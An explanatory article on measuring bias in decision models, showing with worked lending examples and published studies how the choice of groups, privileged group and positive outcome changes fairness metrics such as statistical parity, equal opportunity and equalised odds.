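# Defining bias for an application: who chooses the groups and the positive outcome, and how those choices settle what is measured

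## What has to be decided before bias can be measured

Banks, employers, universities and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a place, and to judge who is likely to reoffend. These models learn from records of past cases and can reproduce any unequal treatment in them. Researchers in machine learning and software engineering therefore try to measure the models' bias, usually by comparing results for different groups of people. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced IBM's open-source toolkit of that name, cites a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and notes that different definitions produce entirely different outcomes. Before anyone can choose among these definitions, someone has to make decisions that no formula supplies, including which groups to compare and which outcome counts as positive.

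Suppose a lender uses a credit model to assess 400 applicants, 200 men and 200 women. In each group, 100 would repay a loan and 100 would not. The model decides as follows.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay, approved | 90 | 90 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 10 |
| Would not repay, approved | 40 | 10 |
| Would not repay, refused | 60 | 90 |

This is a made-up case and an easy one, since a real lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them.

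The lender can't yet say whether the model is biased. It has split the 400 applicants by sex, but it could also split them by age or nationality, and the table has no counts for those. Which sex is disadvantaged also depends on the outcome considered. If getting a loan is good, women do worse, with 100 approvals against 130 for men. If getting a loan that the borrower can't repay is a harm, men do worse, because 40 men get one and only 10 women do. The lender has to choose a variable by which to divide people, the groups to compare (with one of them presumed to be ahead), and the result that counts as good for the person who receives it. Together these choices make up the bias definition for the application.

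### Attribute, groups and outcome

The variable that divides people into groups is called the sensitive attribute. Bellamy and colleagues call it the protected attribute, give race, gender, caste and religion as examples, and add that there is no universal list because the attributes depend on the application. *How Fair Are We?* (d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2024), a software-engineering paper on how to specify fairness, describes sensitive variables as those with the potential to lead to discrimination. Neither description is enough for a lender to decide which column to use. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *Counterfactual Fairness*, where whether an attribute is protected is "taken as a primitive", meaning that somebody must supply it from outside the mathematics.

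The law often suggests candidates for the sensitive attribute, and one that a law names as a forbidden ground of discrimination is a protected characteristic. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the legal category from the column that represents it, because the column may be missing or may hold a guess or a stand-in. A lender that deletes the column still has to choose which groups to compare. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that other columns often predict the deleted one, and without it the lender has no direct way to compare the groups.

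The values of the attribute divide people into groups, and the analyst marks one group as privileged and the other as unprivileged. Bellamy and colleagues define the privileged group as the one that has historically been at a systematic advantage. Even for the same attribute, their toolkit can mark different groups as privileged in different applications. It marks men and older people as privileged in German Credit, a set of 1,000 credit records, but women in the data on COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending.

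Other papers identify the privileged group from measurements. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) uses the group that receives the favourable label more often. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) ranks groups by their share of favourable outcomes in the training data, and Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, use the group the model favours. These rules can disagree. Suppose lending has historically favoured men but a lender's model favours women. Under the historical rule, the lender learns that its model runs against the old pattern. The model-preference rule makes women the privileged group by definition, so the label can never turn out to be wrong. Xiao and colleagues do include a check on the data. They compute the correlation between belonging to the supposedly privileged group and having the favourable label, and treat a negative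 value as a sign that the analyst has the groups reversed.

Mislabelling which group is disadvantaged matters once software acts on the label. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used records from an Ontario college to build a replica of its early-warning system, which predicts which students will complete their programmes. One of the six correction methods they tried makes borderline predictions favourable for a "deprived" group and unfavourable for everyone else. Their implementation treated the smallest group as deprived. When students were grouped by residency, that was international students, who already received favourable predictions more often. The correction raised the share of international students with a favourable prediction from 91.6% to 92.1% and lowered the share of domestic students from 75.6% to 71.3%. When the researchers assigned disadvantage by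 the observed gap instead of group size, the same procedure narrowed the gap. The result comes from one replica of one college's system, but the comparison isolates the cause well because only the choice of group changed.

The last thing to decide is the positive outcome, which toolkits call the favourable label. Bellamy and colleagues define it as "an outcome that provides an advantage" to the recipient, such as receiving a loan, being hired or not being arrested. d'Aloisio and colleagues add that it depends on the point of view. A prediction that a customer will sign up for a term deposit may be good for the bank and bad for the customer's finances.

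Taking the recipient's side doesn't always settle which outcome is positive. In the college system, a student wrongly flagged as at risk carries a stigma, but the flag also brings an adviser's help. McConvey and colleagues regard a prediction of success for a struggling student as the more insidious error, because that student never appears on an adviser's list. The prediction that looks favourable therefore harms some of the students who receive it.

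### Four steps and three experts

d'Aloisio and colleagues place these choices at the head of a four-step workflow, which they later automate in a tool called MODNESS. Their running example is a university that selects students with a model and worries about bias against women.

1. *Define bias.* The domain expert and the legal expert name gender as the sensitive attribute, men as the privileged group, women as the unprivileged group and admission as the positive outcome.
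2. *Specify the analysis.* The same two experts state a condition, for instance that men and women should have the same probability of admission. The data scientist proposes a metric that fits the condition, and works with the domain expert to assemble a dataset with the necessary columns.
3. *Implement it.* The data scientist writes a program that takes in the data and returns the value of the metric.
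4. *Judge the result.* The data scientist explains which value would indicate fairness, and the domain and legal experts decide whether the system is fair.

One bias definition can support several analyses. The university could also ask whether high-school grades alone decide admission, which requires another metric and more data, while gender, the two groups and the positive outcome stay the same. The last step also involves a choice. Exact equality is very unlikely in practice, so, as Grazioso and colleagues note, practitioners commonly pick a tolerance, the largest disparity they will still accept as fair.

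The domain expert in this account is whoever runs the process being examined, such as the person in charge of admissions or the developer of a recommender system. The legal expert advises on regulations where necessary. *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same division of labour, in which decision makers and domain experts identify the groups and establish the positive outcome, and engineers then build to that requirement.

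The decision subject, the person the system makes a decision about, appears in neither account. For the lender, the domain expert would presumably be a credit manager, so an employee of the lender would say what counts as an advantage to a borrower. d'Aloisio and colleagues derived their workflow from three toolkits and a set of earlier papers, not from watching organisations at work, so the omission doesn't show that organisations never consult applicants. Researchers can put the question to other people, and in the study *I think this is fair* (2025), participants chose features, metrics and thresholds themselves.

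### The lender's figures under each metric

Suppose the lender chooses sex as the attribute, men as the privileged group, women as the unprivileged group, and approval as the positive outcome. In the formulas below, A is the applicant's group (m or w), and Ŷ is the model's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for approval. Y is the ground truth against which the analyst checks the decision, with Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. So P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w) is the share of women the model approves.

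That share is the group's selection rate. **Statistical parity**, also called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = m)

The model approves 130 of 200 men, or 65%, and 100 of 200 women, or 50%. The toolkit's convention is to subtract the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, which gives 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15. The negative sign means that the privileged group benefits more. Dividing the rates instead gives the disparate impact ratio, 0.50 / 0.65 = 0.77, which is slightly below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule in US employment law.

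**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, looks only at applicants who deserve the positive outcome. Those who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan in either group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = m, Y = 1)

These shares are the true positive rates. Both are 90 out of 100, so the gap is zero.

**Equalised odds** adds a second condition, that applicants who would not repay should also have the same chance of approval in either group:

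P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = m, Y = 0)

These are the false positive rates, 10% for women and 40% for men. The model therefore satisfies equal opportunity and fails equalised odds by 30 points. Toolkits often condense the two conditions into the **average odds difference**, the mean of the two gaps:

½ [(0.10 − 0.40) + (0.90 − 0.90)] = −0.15

Gaps of opposite sign cancel when they are averaged. If the women's true positive rate were 30 points above the men's and the women's false positive rate were 30 points below, the average would be zero even though the model broke both conditions.

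**Predictive parity** starts from the decision and asks how reliable an approval is:

P(Y = 1 | A = w, Ŷ = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = m, Ŷ = 1)

Of the 100 women with a loan, 90 repay (90%), compared with 90 of the 130 men (69%). Grazioso and colleagues associate this kind of condition with the decision maker's point of view, and a lender would care about it because the approved men are much less likely to repay.

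The same 400 decisions show no gap on equal opportunity and a gap of 15 points on statistical parity. The model would fail on statistical parity with a tolerance of 0.10 and pass with a tolerance of 0.20. The table shows that the two metrics differ because the model approves 30 more men than women, and the extra 30 are all men who would not repay. *Software Fairness Dilemma* treats a high false positive rate as a sign that a group is favoured, since the group's unqualified members also get the good result. That interpretation depends on the lender's earlier decision that approval is good for whoever receives it.

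Hardt and colleagues have two objections to statistical parity. The first is that parity can hold even when a lender selects carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This lender could reach parity by keeping its decisions about men and approving 130 women at random. The second is that when the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. This second objection doesn't apply here, because half of each group would repay and a perfect model would approve 100 men and 100 women.

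All these formulas depend on which outcome the program codes as 1. This is called the positive class, but it need not be the positive outcome. Hardt and colleagues code not defaulting on a loan as 1, while Kusner and colleagues code defaulting as 1. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) defines 1 as "accepted or positive" but then uses reoffending as its example. A false positive there is a person whom the system wrongly expects to reoffend, whereas in the lender's case it is a person who gets a loan and then defaults. If the lender's program coded default as 1 and someone ran the equal opportunity formula unchanged, the formula would compare the shares of defaulters whom the model refuses, 60% of the men and 90% of the women, and return a gap of 30 points instead of zero.

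### Bias against one person

Everything computed so far concerns group bias. d'Aloisio and colleagues distinguish this from individual bias, which concerns how a system treats a person regardless of their group. Their example is a student who gets into a university only because the rector is a relative. The lender's table can't show such a case because it has no data on individual applicants.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires a system to treat similar individuals similarly, using a measure of similarity designed for the task. Someone therefore also has to decide what makes individuals similar before bias can be measured. Grazioso and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's remark that treating like cases alike is an empty rule until someone decides which similarities count.

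A common shortcut is to call two people similar if they differ only in the sensitive attribute. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) applies this by switching only that attribute in a person's record and checking whether the prediction changes. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution as it would if they had belonged to another group and everything caused by group membership had changed too. In their example, a car insurer charges more for red cars without looking at race. Members of one race prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. Switching race in the record doesn't change the price, so the simple test finds no bias. Under the causal definition, changing the owner's race can also change the colour of the car, and therefore the price.

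*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) defines a measure called consistency, which compares each person's prediction with the predictions for their nearest neighbours in the data. A value close to one means that similar people get similar results. Consistency does not require choosing a privileged group or a positive outcome, but the lender would have to decide which columns make two applicants neighbours and how much weight each column should have.

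## Formal analysis: how groups and outcome determine which metrics apply

If the bias definition changes while the lender's 400 decisions stay the same, we can use algebra to calculate the effect on each metric without new data.

### Reversing the positive outcome

So far the lender has treated approval as the positive outcome. Suppose it decides that a loan the borrower can't afford does more damage than a refusal, and names refusal as the positive outcome instead. The model still refuses 70 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, so 35% of men and 50% of women now get the positive outcome. Each difference below is the women's value minus the men's.

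| Metric | Approval is positive | Refusal is positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity difference | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Ratio of rates, women to men | 0.77 | 1.43 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | +0.30 |
| Equalised odds, size of the larger gap | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Predictive parity difference | +0.21 | +0.04 |

The statistical parity difference keeps its size and changes sign, because each refusal rate is one minus an approval rate. Women were 15 points behind and are now 15 points ahead, so they count as the favoured group. The ratio becomes (1 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.65) = 1.43, whereas inverting 0.77 would give 1.30. If the lender puts the group now behind in the numerator, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, which is further below the four-fifths threshold than the original 0.77.

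Equal opportunity changes most. It now compares refusal rates among applicants who would default, which are 90% for women and 60% for men. These rates are one minus the original false positive rates, so the metric now compares false positive rates, and its gap goes from zero to 30 points. Miscoding the positive class gave the same gap by accident, but here the lender chose the reversal deliberately. Equalised odds includes both comparisons, so the reversal only swaps them.

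When refusal is the positive outcome, predictive parity compares the share of refused applicants in each group who would have defaulted. That share is 90% for women (90 of 100) and 86% for men (60 of 70). With a tolerance of 0.10, the model passes predictive parity and fails equal opportunity. These results are reversed when approval is the positive outcome.

Making a test easier can also raise the ratio of the groups' failure rates while lowering the ratio of their pass rates. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, gives the example of a test that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. The disadvantaged group's failure rate is 1.85 times the other's, while the advantaged group's pass rate is 1.27 times the other's. If the pass mark is lowered until 5% and about 13% fail (assuming normally distributed scores), the failure ratio rises to 2.60 and the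 pass ratio falls to 1.09. Whether the easier test is fairer therefore depends on whether the analyst counts passes or failures. Scanlan concludes that neither ratio measures the underlying difference between groups unless the analyst allows for how common the outcome is. He extends the warning to percentage-point differences, which fall from 17 to 8 in this example.

Institutions sometimes choose the outcome by convention. In 2005, US health statisticians recommended using the adverse outcome to measure all disparities, and Scanlan objects that this replaces one misleading measure with another. The problem affects comparisons between age groups as well as ethnic groups. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* (Shannin and Brumback, 2022) shows that the relative risks of death and survival lead to different conclusions about which age group of Covid patients suffered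 more from Mexico's health system. In research on discrimination, *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) keeps separate ratios for refusals and approvals and assigns them to different legal systems. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) questions whether such assignments are coherent.

### Valuing four results instead of two

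Naming refusal as the positive outcome wrongly counts it as a benefit even to the ten men and ten women who would have repaid. A loan helps some borrowers and harms others, and a single favourable label can't represent both effects. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) suggests that a bank ask representatives of the applicants, or outside experts, to value each combination of decision and repayment. In its example, a default damages the borrower's chances of future credit, while a creditworthy applicant who is refused loses only the time it takes to apply elsewhere, provided another bank will lend.

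*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) models a repaid loan as raising the borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default as lowering it by 150. With these values, and with refused applicants' scores unchanged, the men in the lender's table gain 90 × 75 − 40 × 150 = 750 points in total, an average of 3.75 across all 200. The women gain 90 × 75 − 10 × 150 = 5,250 points, an average of 26.25.

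So the women get fewer loans but end up better off. The only difference between the groups is that 30 men who wouldn't repay get loans and default, while 30 such women are refused. The women are therefore better off whenever a default is worse for the borrower than a refusal, whatever the exact values.

Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, apply the same idea to a mortgage on a house worth 300,000. They value a repaid mortgage at 310,000 to the borrower, a mortgage that ends in default at 160,000, and a refusal at 190,000, because the refused applicant pays rent but keeps their savings. On these figures, default is again worse than refusal, but a mortgage is still the better prospect for anyone with more than a one-in-five chance of repaying. This supports counting default as a harm, but not treating refusal as the good outcome for applicants in general.

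They then suppose that the bank approves 80% of applicants in each of two groups, which satisfies statistical parity, but that 95% of approved borrowers repay in one group and 90% in the other. The first group is better off by 150,000 × (0.76 − 0.72) = 6,000 per applicant. The valuations are illustrative, and using the same ones for every borrower is a strong assumption because one family may have far more savings than another.

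Fadina and Schmidt also prove that if the relevant probabilities differ between groups by at most ε, and the relevant differences between valuations are at most K, the gap in value can't exceed 3εK. Without a limit on K, even a tiny difference in probabilities allows an arbitrarily large gap. The lender's tolerance of 0.10 on approval rates therefore doesn't limit the harm to borrowers until someone has specified how bad a default is.

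### Redrawing the groups

A change of groups can hide a gap altogether. Suppose a larger lender divides its applicants by nationality.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Rate | Ratio to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 1.00 |
| B | 900 | 540 | 60% | 1.00 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.33 |
| B and C merged | 1,000 | 560 | 56% | 0.93 |

If the lender compares A with everyone else, the ratio is 0.93 and the model passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, even though C gets loans at a third of A's rate. B outnumbers C nine to one, so the merged rate, an average weighted by size, is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%. If the lender refused every applicant in C, the merged ratio would still be 0.90.

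The same averaging affects error rates. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a system that is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another. Its overall accuracy is still 90%.

With three or more groups, the lender also has to choose a reference group. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper on an open-source audit toolkit, lists three options: the largest group, the group with the lowest value of the metric, and a historically favoured group that the analyst fixes in advance. The US four-fifths rule instead compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

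These choices can change the result. Suppose the lender approves 60% of A, 72% of B and 50% of C. If A is the fixed reference, C's ratio is 0.83, which passes. If the reference is instead the group with the highest approval rate, which is B, C's ratio is 0.69, which fails.

An analyst who uses a fixed reference group can also miss a disadvantage to that group by wrongly presuming it is ahead and checking only for ratios below 0.8. Saleiro and colleagues avoid this by requiring the ratio to lie between τ and 1/τ, or between 0.8 and 1.25 when τ = 0.8. Using the highest rate as the reference can be unreliable, because a handful of applicants who all happened to get loans could become the standard for everyone else.

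Age has no ready-made groups, so the analyst has to choose cut-offs. For example, four age bands of 100 applicants each might have approval rates of 40% under 25, 60% from 25 to 39, 60% from 40 to 59, and 40% from 60 upwards. A single cut at 40 gives two groups that both have an approval rate of 50%. A cut at 25 instead puts the younger group at a disadvantage, with an approval rate 0.75 times that of the older group, and a cut at 60 puts the older group at the same disadvantage.

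Saleiro and colleagues found a pattern like this when they audited a model that chose people for help to keep them from reoffending. Among the people the model left out, 6% of those aged 18 to 25 went on to reoffend, compared with 3% of those aged 36 to 55. The age bands just below and just above 36 to 55 had rates about one and a half times that group's rate.

Comparing groups by one attribute at a time can also miss gaps between combinations of attributes. Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 male citizens, 30 of 100 female citizens, 30 of 100 male foreigners and 70 of 100 female foreigners. The approval rate is 50% for men, women, citizens and foreigners, but female citizens get loans at less than half the rate of male citizens. Barocas and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for combinations as well as single attributes. They cite *Gender Shades*, which found that commercial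 gender classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women or darker-skinned people overall.

Combining attributes creates more groups with fewer people in each. Two sexes, five age bands and six nationalities make 60 groups, so the original lender's 400 applicants would average fewer than seven per group. Barocas and colleagues distinguish an exploratory evaluation, which looks for possible gaps, from a confirmatory one, which tests a stated hypothesis and needs enough people in every group. With so few applicants per group, only an exploratory evaluation is possible.

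### Which metrics need to know who would repay

Statistical parity can be calculated from decisions and group membership alone. Equal opportunity and equalised odds also require data on who would repay, which a real lender never learns about the people it refuses. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes this point about false negatives, which in lending are creditworthy applicants who were refused a loan. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) includes this missing data in its lending simulation, where a refusal produces no repayment record.

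The lender would therefore see only the approved rows of its table. It could calculate predictive parity, which concerns only approved applicants, but not either group's true or false positive rate. If refusal were the positive outcome, it couldn't calculate predictive parity either, because that metric would then depend on what the refused applicants would have done. The choice of positive outcome thus affects which metrics a lender can compute, as well as their values.

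Existing records can also be wrong. Suppose the original lender's staff quietly extend deadlines for some men, so that 50 of the 100 men who wouldn't repay are recorded as good payers. If the staff choose these men at random, the model approves 20 of them. The files then show 150 creditworthy men, of whom the model approves 110, or 73%. Women's true positive rate is still 90%, so the measured equal opportunity gap is 17 points in women's favour, when the true gap is zero. The men's false positive rate stays at 40%, because the model approves 20 of the 50 men still recorded as defaulters. Statistical parity doesn't change, because it doesn't use repayment records.

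*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) proves a related result for models that approve everyone above a threshold. When the labels overstate the advantaged group's qualifications, thresholds set on the biased data still satisfy statistical parity and equal false positive rates, but they violate equal true positive rates. If good payers were instead randomly recorded as defaulters, the errors would distort the false positive rates and leave the true positive rates intact. The lender's choice of positive outcome determines which of these two rates equal opportunity compares, and therefore whether thresholds that satisfy it on biased records would also satisfy it on accurate ones.

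Label errors can cause trouble even when they don't favour one group. In the experiments in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), the same level of label error changed the minority group's calibration error (the mismatch between predicted and actual frequencies) about 1.5 times as much as the majority's. Those errors were synthetic, and real ones may do less damage. Barocas and colleagues call an evaluation meaningless if nobody can establish the extent or nature of the mislabelling. That is fair for metrics that compare errors, but too strong for statistical parity, which can be calculated without labels.

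### When the groups really differ

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even with perfect records, the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. Unequal error rates therefore don't by themselves show that a model is bad.

Suppose a lender serves two districts, North and South, with 100 applicants from each. In both districts, 90% of people with a steady income repay, and 50% of people with an irregular income do. The lender approves everyone with a steady income and nobody else. In the North, 80 applicants have a steady income, and in the South, 20 do.

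| | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady income, all approved | 80 | 20 |
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 18 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 88% | 31% |
| Share of approved who repay | 90% | 90% |

The lender treats people with the same income identically, and an approval is equally reliable in both districts. The equal opportunity gap is still 57 points, because most creditworthy people in the South are in the income group that the lender refuses.

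Pfohl and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the groups differ in their characteristics but the link between those characteristics and the outcome is the same. They contrast it with label shift, in which the groups differ in the share of people who would repay, but the characteristics of people who would repay are distributed the same way in both groups, as are those of people who wouldn't. Under label shift, a model that ignores group membership has equal true and false positive rates across groups, which is what equalised odds requires. Label shift is the only one of the simple situations they analyse in which good prediction can be expected to satisfy that criterion.

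As a remedy, they propose reweighting the data before comparing performance so that, for example, both districts have the same mix of incomes. This would remove the gap in the example above. They acknowledge that a very poor model that ignores group membership would also pass this check, since it would make equally poor predictions about people with the same income. If the data leave some people out, such as the lender's refused applicants, both the ordinary and reweighted comparisons may be invalid unless the analyst knows how the selection worked.

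Adjusting for income also raises a moral objection. If employers in the South discriminate, irregular incomes are part of the injustice, and the adjustment hides it. Pfohl and colleagues assume that predicting the recorded outcome accurately for every group serves fairness, but they warn readers not to take this for granted. A lender can use the method to find that income accounts for the gap, but someone still has to decide whether that justifies the gap.

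### Why the main metrics can't all hold

In the two districts, predictive parity holds and equal opportunity fails. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when base rates differ, meaning that a larger share of one group than of another would repay. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) writes a group's selection rate in a form that makes the reason visible:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

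Suppose a lending model has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. In the first group, 50% of applicants would repay, and in the second, 20% would. The selection rates are 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, so statistical parity fails. Predictive parity also fails, because 90% of approved applicants in the first group repay, compared with 69% in the second.

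Equalised odds and statistical parity can both hold here only if the true and false positive rates are equal. The model then approves good and bad payers at the same rate, which makes it useless. Equalised odds and predictive parity can both hold only if the model never approves a bad payer or never approves a good one. Saleiro and colleagues cite earlier proofs of the corresponding conflict for risk scores.

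The original lender avoids this conflict only because it grouped its applicants by sex, and its men and women have the same base rate. If it had grouped them by age, the base rates might have differed. Reversing the positive outcome would not remove the conflict, because groups with different shares of good payers also have different shares of bad ones.

### Decision trees for choosing a metric

If the metrics conflict, someone has to choose between them, and several researchers have drawn decision trees to help. Saleiro and colleagues drew theirs after data scientists and policymakers tried an early version of the toolkit and complained that it included many metrics but no way to connect them to the problem they were working on.

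The tree's main question is whether the intervention helps or hurts the person who receives it. If it is punitive, such as an inspection that can lead to a fine, the tree directs the user to false positives, the people who suffer the intervention without cause. If it is assistive, such as housing support, the user is directed to false negatives, the people who needed help and didn't get it.

Whether the lender's model looks fair depends on which outcome the lender treats as positive. Choosing that outcome means deciding whether a loan helps or harms the borrower. If a loan is help, the relevant errors are refusals of people who would repay. The model refuses 10% of them in each group, so it looks fair. If a loan to someone who can't repay is a harm, the relevant errors are approvals of such borrowers. The model approves 40% of men who can't repay and 10% of women who can't.

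It also protects against the coding problem. A lender that codes predicted default as 1 would treat refusal as a punitive intervention and look at false positives, which are again the good payers it refused.

Some interventions both help and hurt, like the flag in the Ontario college's early-warning system. Saleiro and colleagues examined both kinds of error in a similar case, a police department's system that selects officers for extra training or counselling.

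The choice of metric also depends on how many people can receive the intervention. In the reoffending project, the city could help 150 people out of about 400,000. Choosing at random would have found a future reoffender 4.4% of the time, which implies about 17,600 reoffenders in total. Even a perfect model would have missed more than 99% of them, so comparing the share missed in each group would show almost nothing. Saleiro and colleagues instead compared the false omission rate, the share of people not selected who went on to reoffend. It was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, the reference group.

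*Understanding Fairness Requirements for ML-based Software* (Baresi and Criscuolo, 2023) offers another tree, which *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang) describes question by question. The first question is whether past knowledge is relevant, which for the lender means whether it has repayment records and trusts them. If not, the remaining questions concern only the predictions and the attributes that may legitimately affect them. Statistical parity is on this branch because it needs no ground truth.

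If past knowledge is relevant, the tree branches on whether the user cares about wrong predictions, correct ones or both. A user who cares about wrong predictions must specify whether false negatives or false positives matter and how conservative the decisions should be. This choice also depends on the bias definition, because a lender can't say which errors matter until it has specified whom a loan helps or harms. A user who cares about correct predictions must specify how to balance them against past decisions.

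Criscuolo and colleagues add a causal branch for users who want to know what would happen if the causes of an outcome were different. One question in this branch is whether the analysis concerns groups or individuals. None of the questions they describe is about which groups to compare, so the larger lender could answer them all carefully and still merge B with C.

There is also little evidence yet that such trees lead people to better choices. Criscuolo and colleagues say that theirs still needs testing in real situations, and *Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021) assumes for its argument that the field will agree on a tree. A more modest use is to record the reasoning behind a choice. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) presents the Fairness Compass, an online tree in which users can highlight the path they took and attach a reason to each answer.

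### Objections to the groups themselves

This analysis treats the sensitive attribute as a column with fixed values. Barocas and colleagues point out that race and gender are categories that people constructed and dispute, and that they vary between societies and periods. Someone has to assign each person to a category, and each method has drawbacks. Official documents may record a gender that the person rejects. Asking people is better but often impossible. Guessing from a face or a name can be wrong, and it implies that all members of a group share some visible trait.

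An evaluator could instead use observable properties, such as skin tone or hair length. This avoids some of the difficulty, though even "short" hair needs a definition. But the results are harder to use, because an evaluation by hair length can't establish whether a system disadvantages women. Race and gender can affect who gets a loan even if people invented the categories, and Barocas and colleagues note that some of the most disadvantaged groups in society are defined by them.

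A separate problem is that a protected attribute may not divide into one privileged and one unprivileged group. Caste, which Bellamy and colleagues list as a protected attribute, comprises a great many communities in India. Their standing varies by region, and a community can be disadvantaged relative to one neighbour but advantaged relative to another. The official categories for affirmative action (Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes) each combine many of these communities.

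Suppose a lender approves 70%, 50% and 30% of applicants from three such communities. Grouping the middle community with the privileged hides its disadvantage relative to the first, while grouping it with the unprivileged hides its advantage over the third.

Coarse groups are a reasonable first check for disparities. A merged group's approval rate is an average of its communities' rates, so if every community had the same rate, every merged group would too. A gap between two coarse groups therefore means that at least some of the communities within them have different rates. But merging can also hide a disparity, as it did with B and C, so a small gap doesn't prove that the smaller communities are doing well.

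The defence doesn't address the objection some people have to being counted. Barocas and colleagues warn that some people may not want the evaluation at all, because a dataset that records their group membership can be used against them.

### Systems that produce text

A chatbot's written answer often contains no approval or refusal for the lender's formulas to count. An evaluator can still divide the users, or the people mentioned in the text, into groups, but a rule for scoring the text replaces the positive outcome.

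For some language systems, the rule is fairly uncontroversial. Barocas and colleagues describe a comparison of speech-recognition systems by word error rate, and hardly any speaker benefits from a wrong transcript. They also name harms that a performance score doesn't capture, such as output that stereotypes, demeans or omits people, but exclude them from their method.

With open-ended answers, the evaluator again has to decide which outcome is positive. For example, a chatbot might warn women more often than men when they ask whether to take out a large loan. The chatbot favours women if evaluators score a warning as useful advice, but men if they score it as discouragement. As with the mortgage, the better scoring rule might depend on whether the person asking could afford the loan, which the evaluator would need to know first.

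The ordinary metrics apply when someone uses a chatbot to choose between applicants, because the chatbot is making a decision. They don't cover the explanation it writes alongside its choice, which needs its own scoring rule.

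## Re-analysis of data: how much the result moves when the definition changes

The lenders in the examples so far are invented, with numbers chosen to make each effect easy to see. Researchers test how much a fairness score changes on real records by keeping the data fixed, changing the definition of the groups or the outcome, and recalculating the score.

### One model, 28 scores

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, did this on a large scale with US census data. They used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every combination of the choices they identify and report all the results instead of one. Their models predicted whether people under 65 with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance, with race as the sensitive attribute.

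They built 61,440 models by combining nine design choices, such as the type of model, the columns it could use and the cut-off for a positive prediction. Then they scored every model in 28 ways without altering the model or its predictions. The 28 ways combine three choices:

- *How to group people.* The analyst compares white people with everyone else, or compares nine racial groups separately.
- *Whether to drop groups.* Some models had no training data on certain racial groups, in most cases the smallest. The analyst either tests on those groups anyway or leaves them out of the test data too.
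- *Whom to test on.* The analyst uses the whole test set or one of six subsets: the largest region, the region with the largest share of the privileged group, Los Angeles, San Francisco, people outside the military, or US citizens.

The score was the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. It runs from 0 (no gap) to 1. With more than two groups, each gap is the largest between any two groups. Reversing the positive outcome would leave the score unchanged, so all the changes in the score come from which people the analyst counts and how the analyst groups them.

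For 94.51% of the models, the score moved by at least 0.9 across the 28 evaluations. For 5.80%, it covered the whole scale, so the same predictions were rated perfectly fair in one evaluation and as unfair as possible in another. Of the two models that Simson and colleagues examined more closely, one scored 1.000 and the other 0.638 on the full test set with nine separate groups, but both could score 0 in other evaluations.

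A company that wants its model to look fair could run all 28 evaluations and publish the best one. Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking, after p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Fairness hacking is hard to detect because each choice can have a respectable reason. Merging groups makes a report simpler, dropping a tiny group protects its members' privacy, and testing in one place saves money. (The COMPAS data come from a single county in Florida.) A company that switched from equalised odds to statistical parity would have to name the new metric, but all 28 evaluations use the same metric name, so a regulator who sees one score can't tell which groups went into it.

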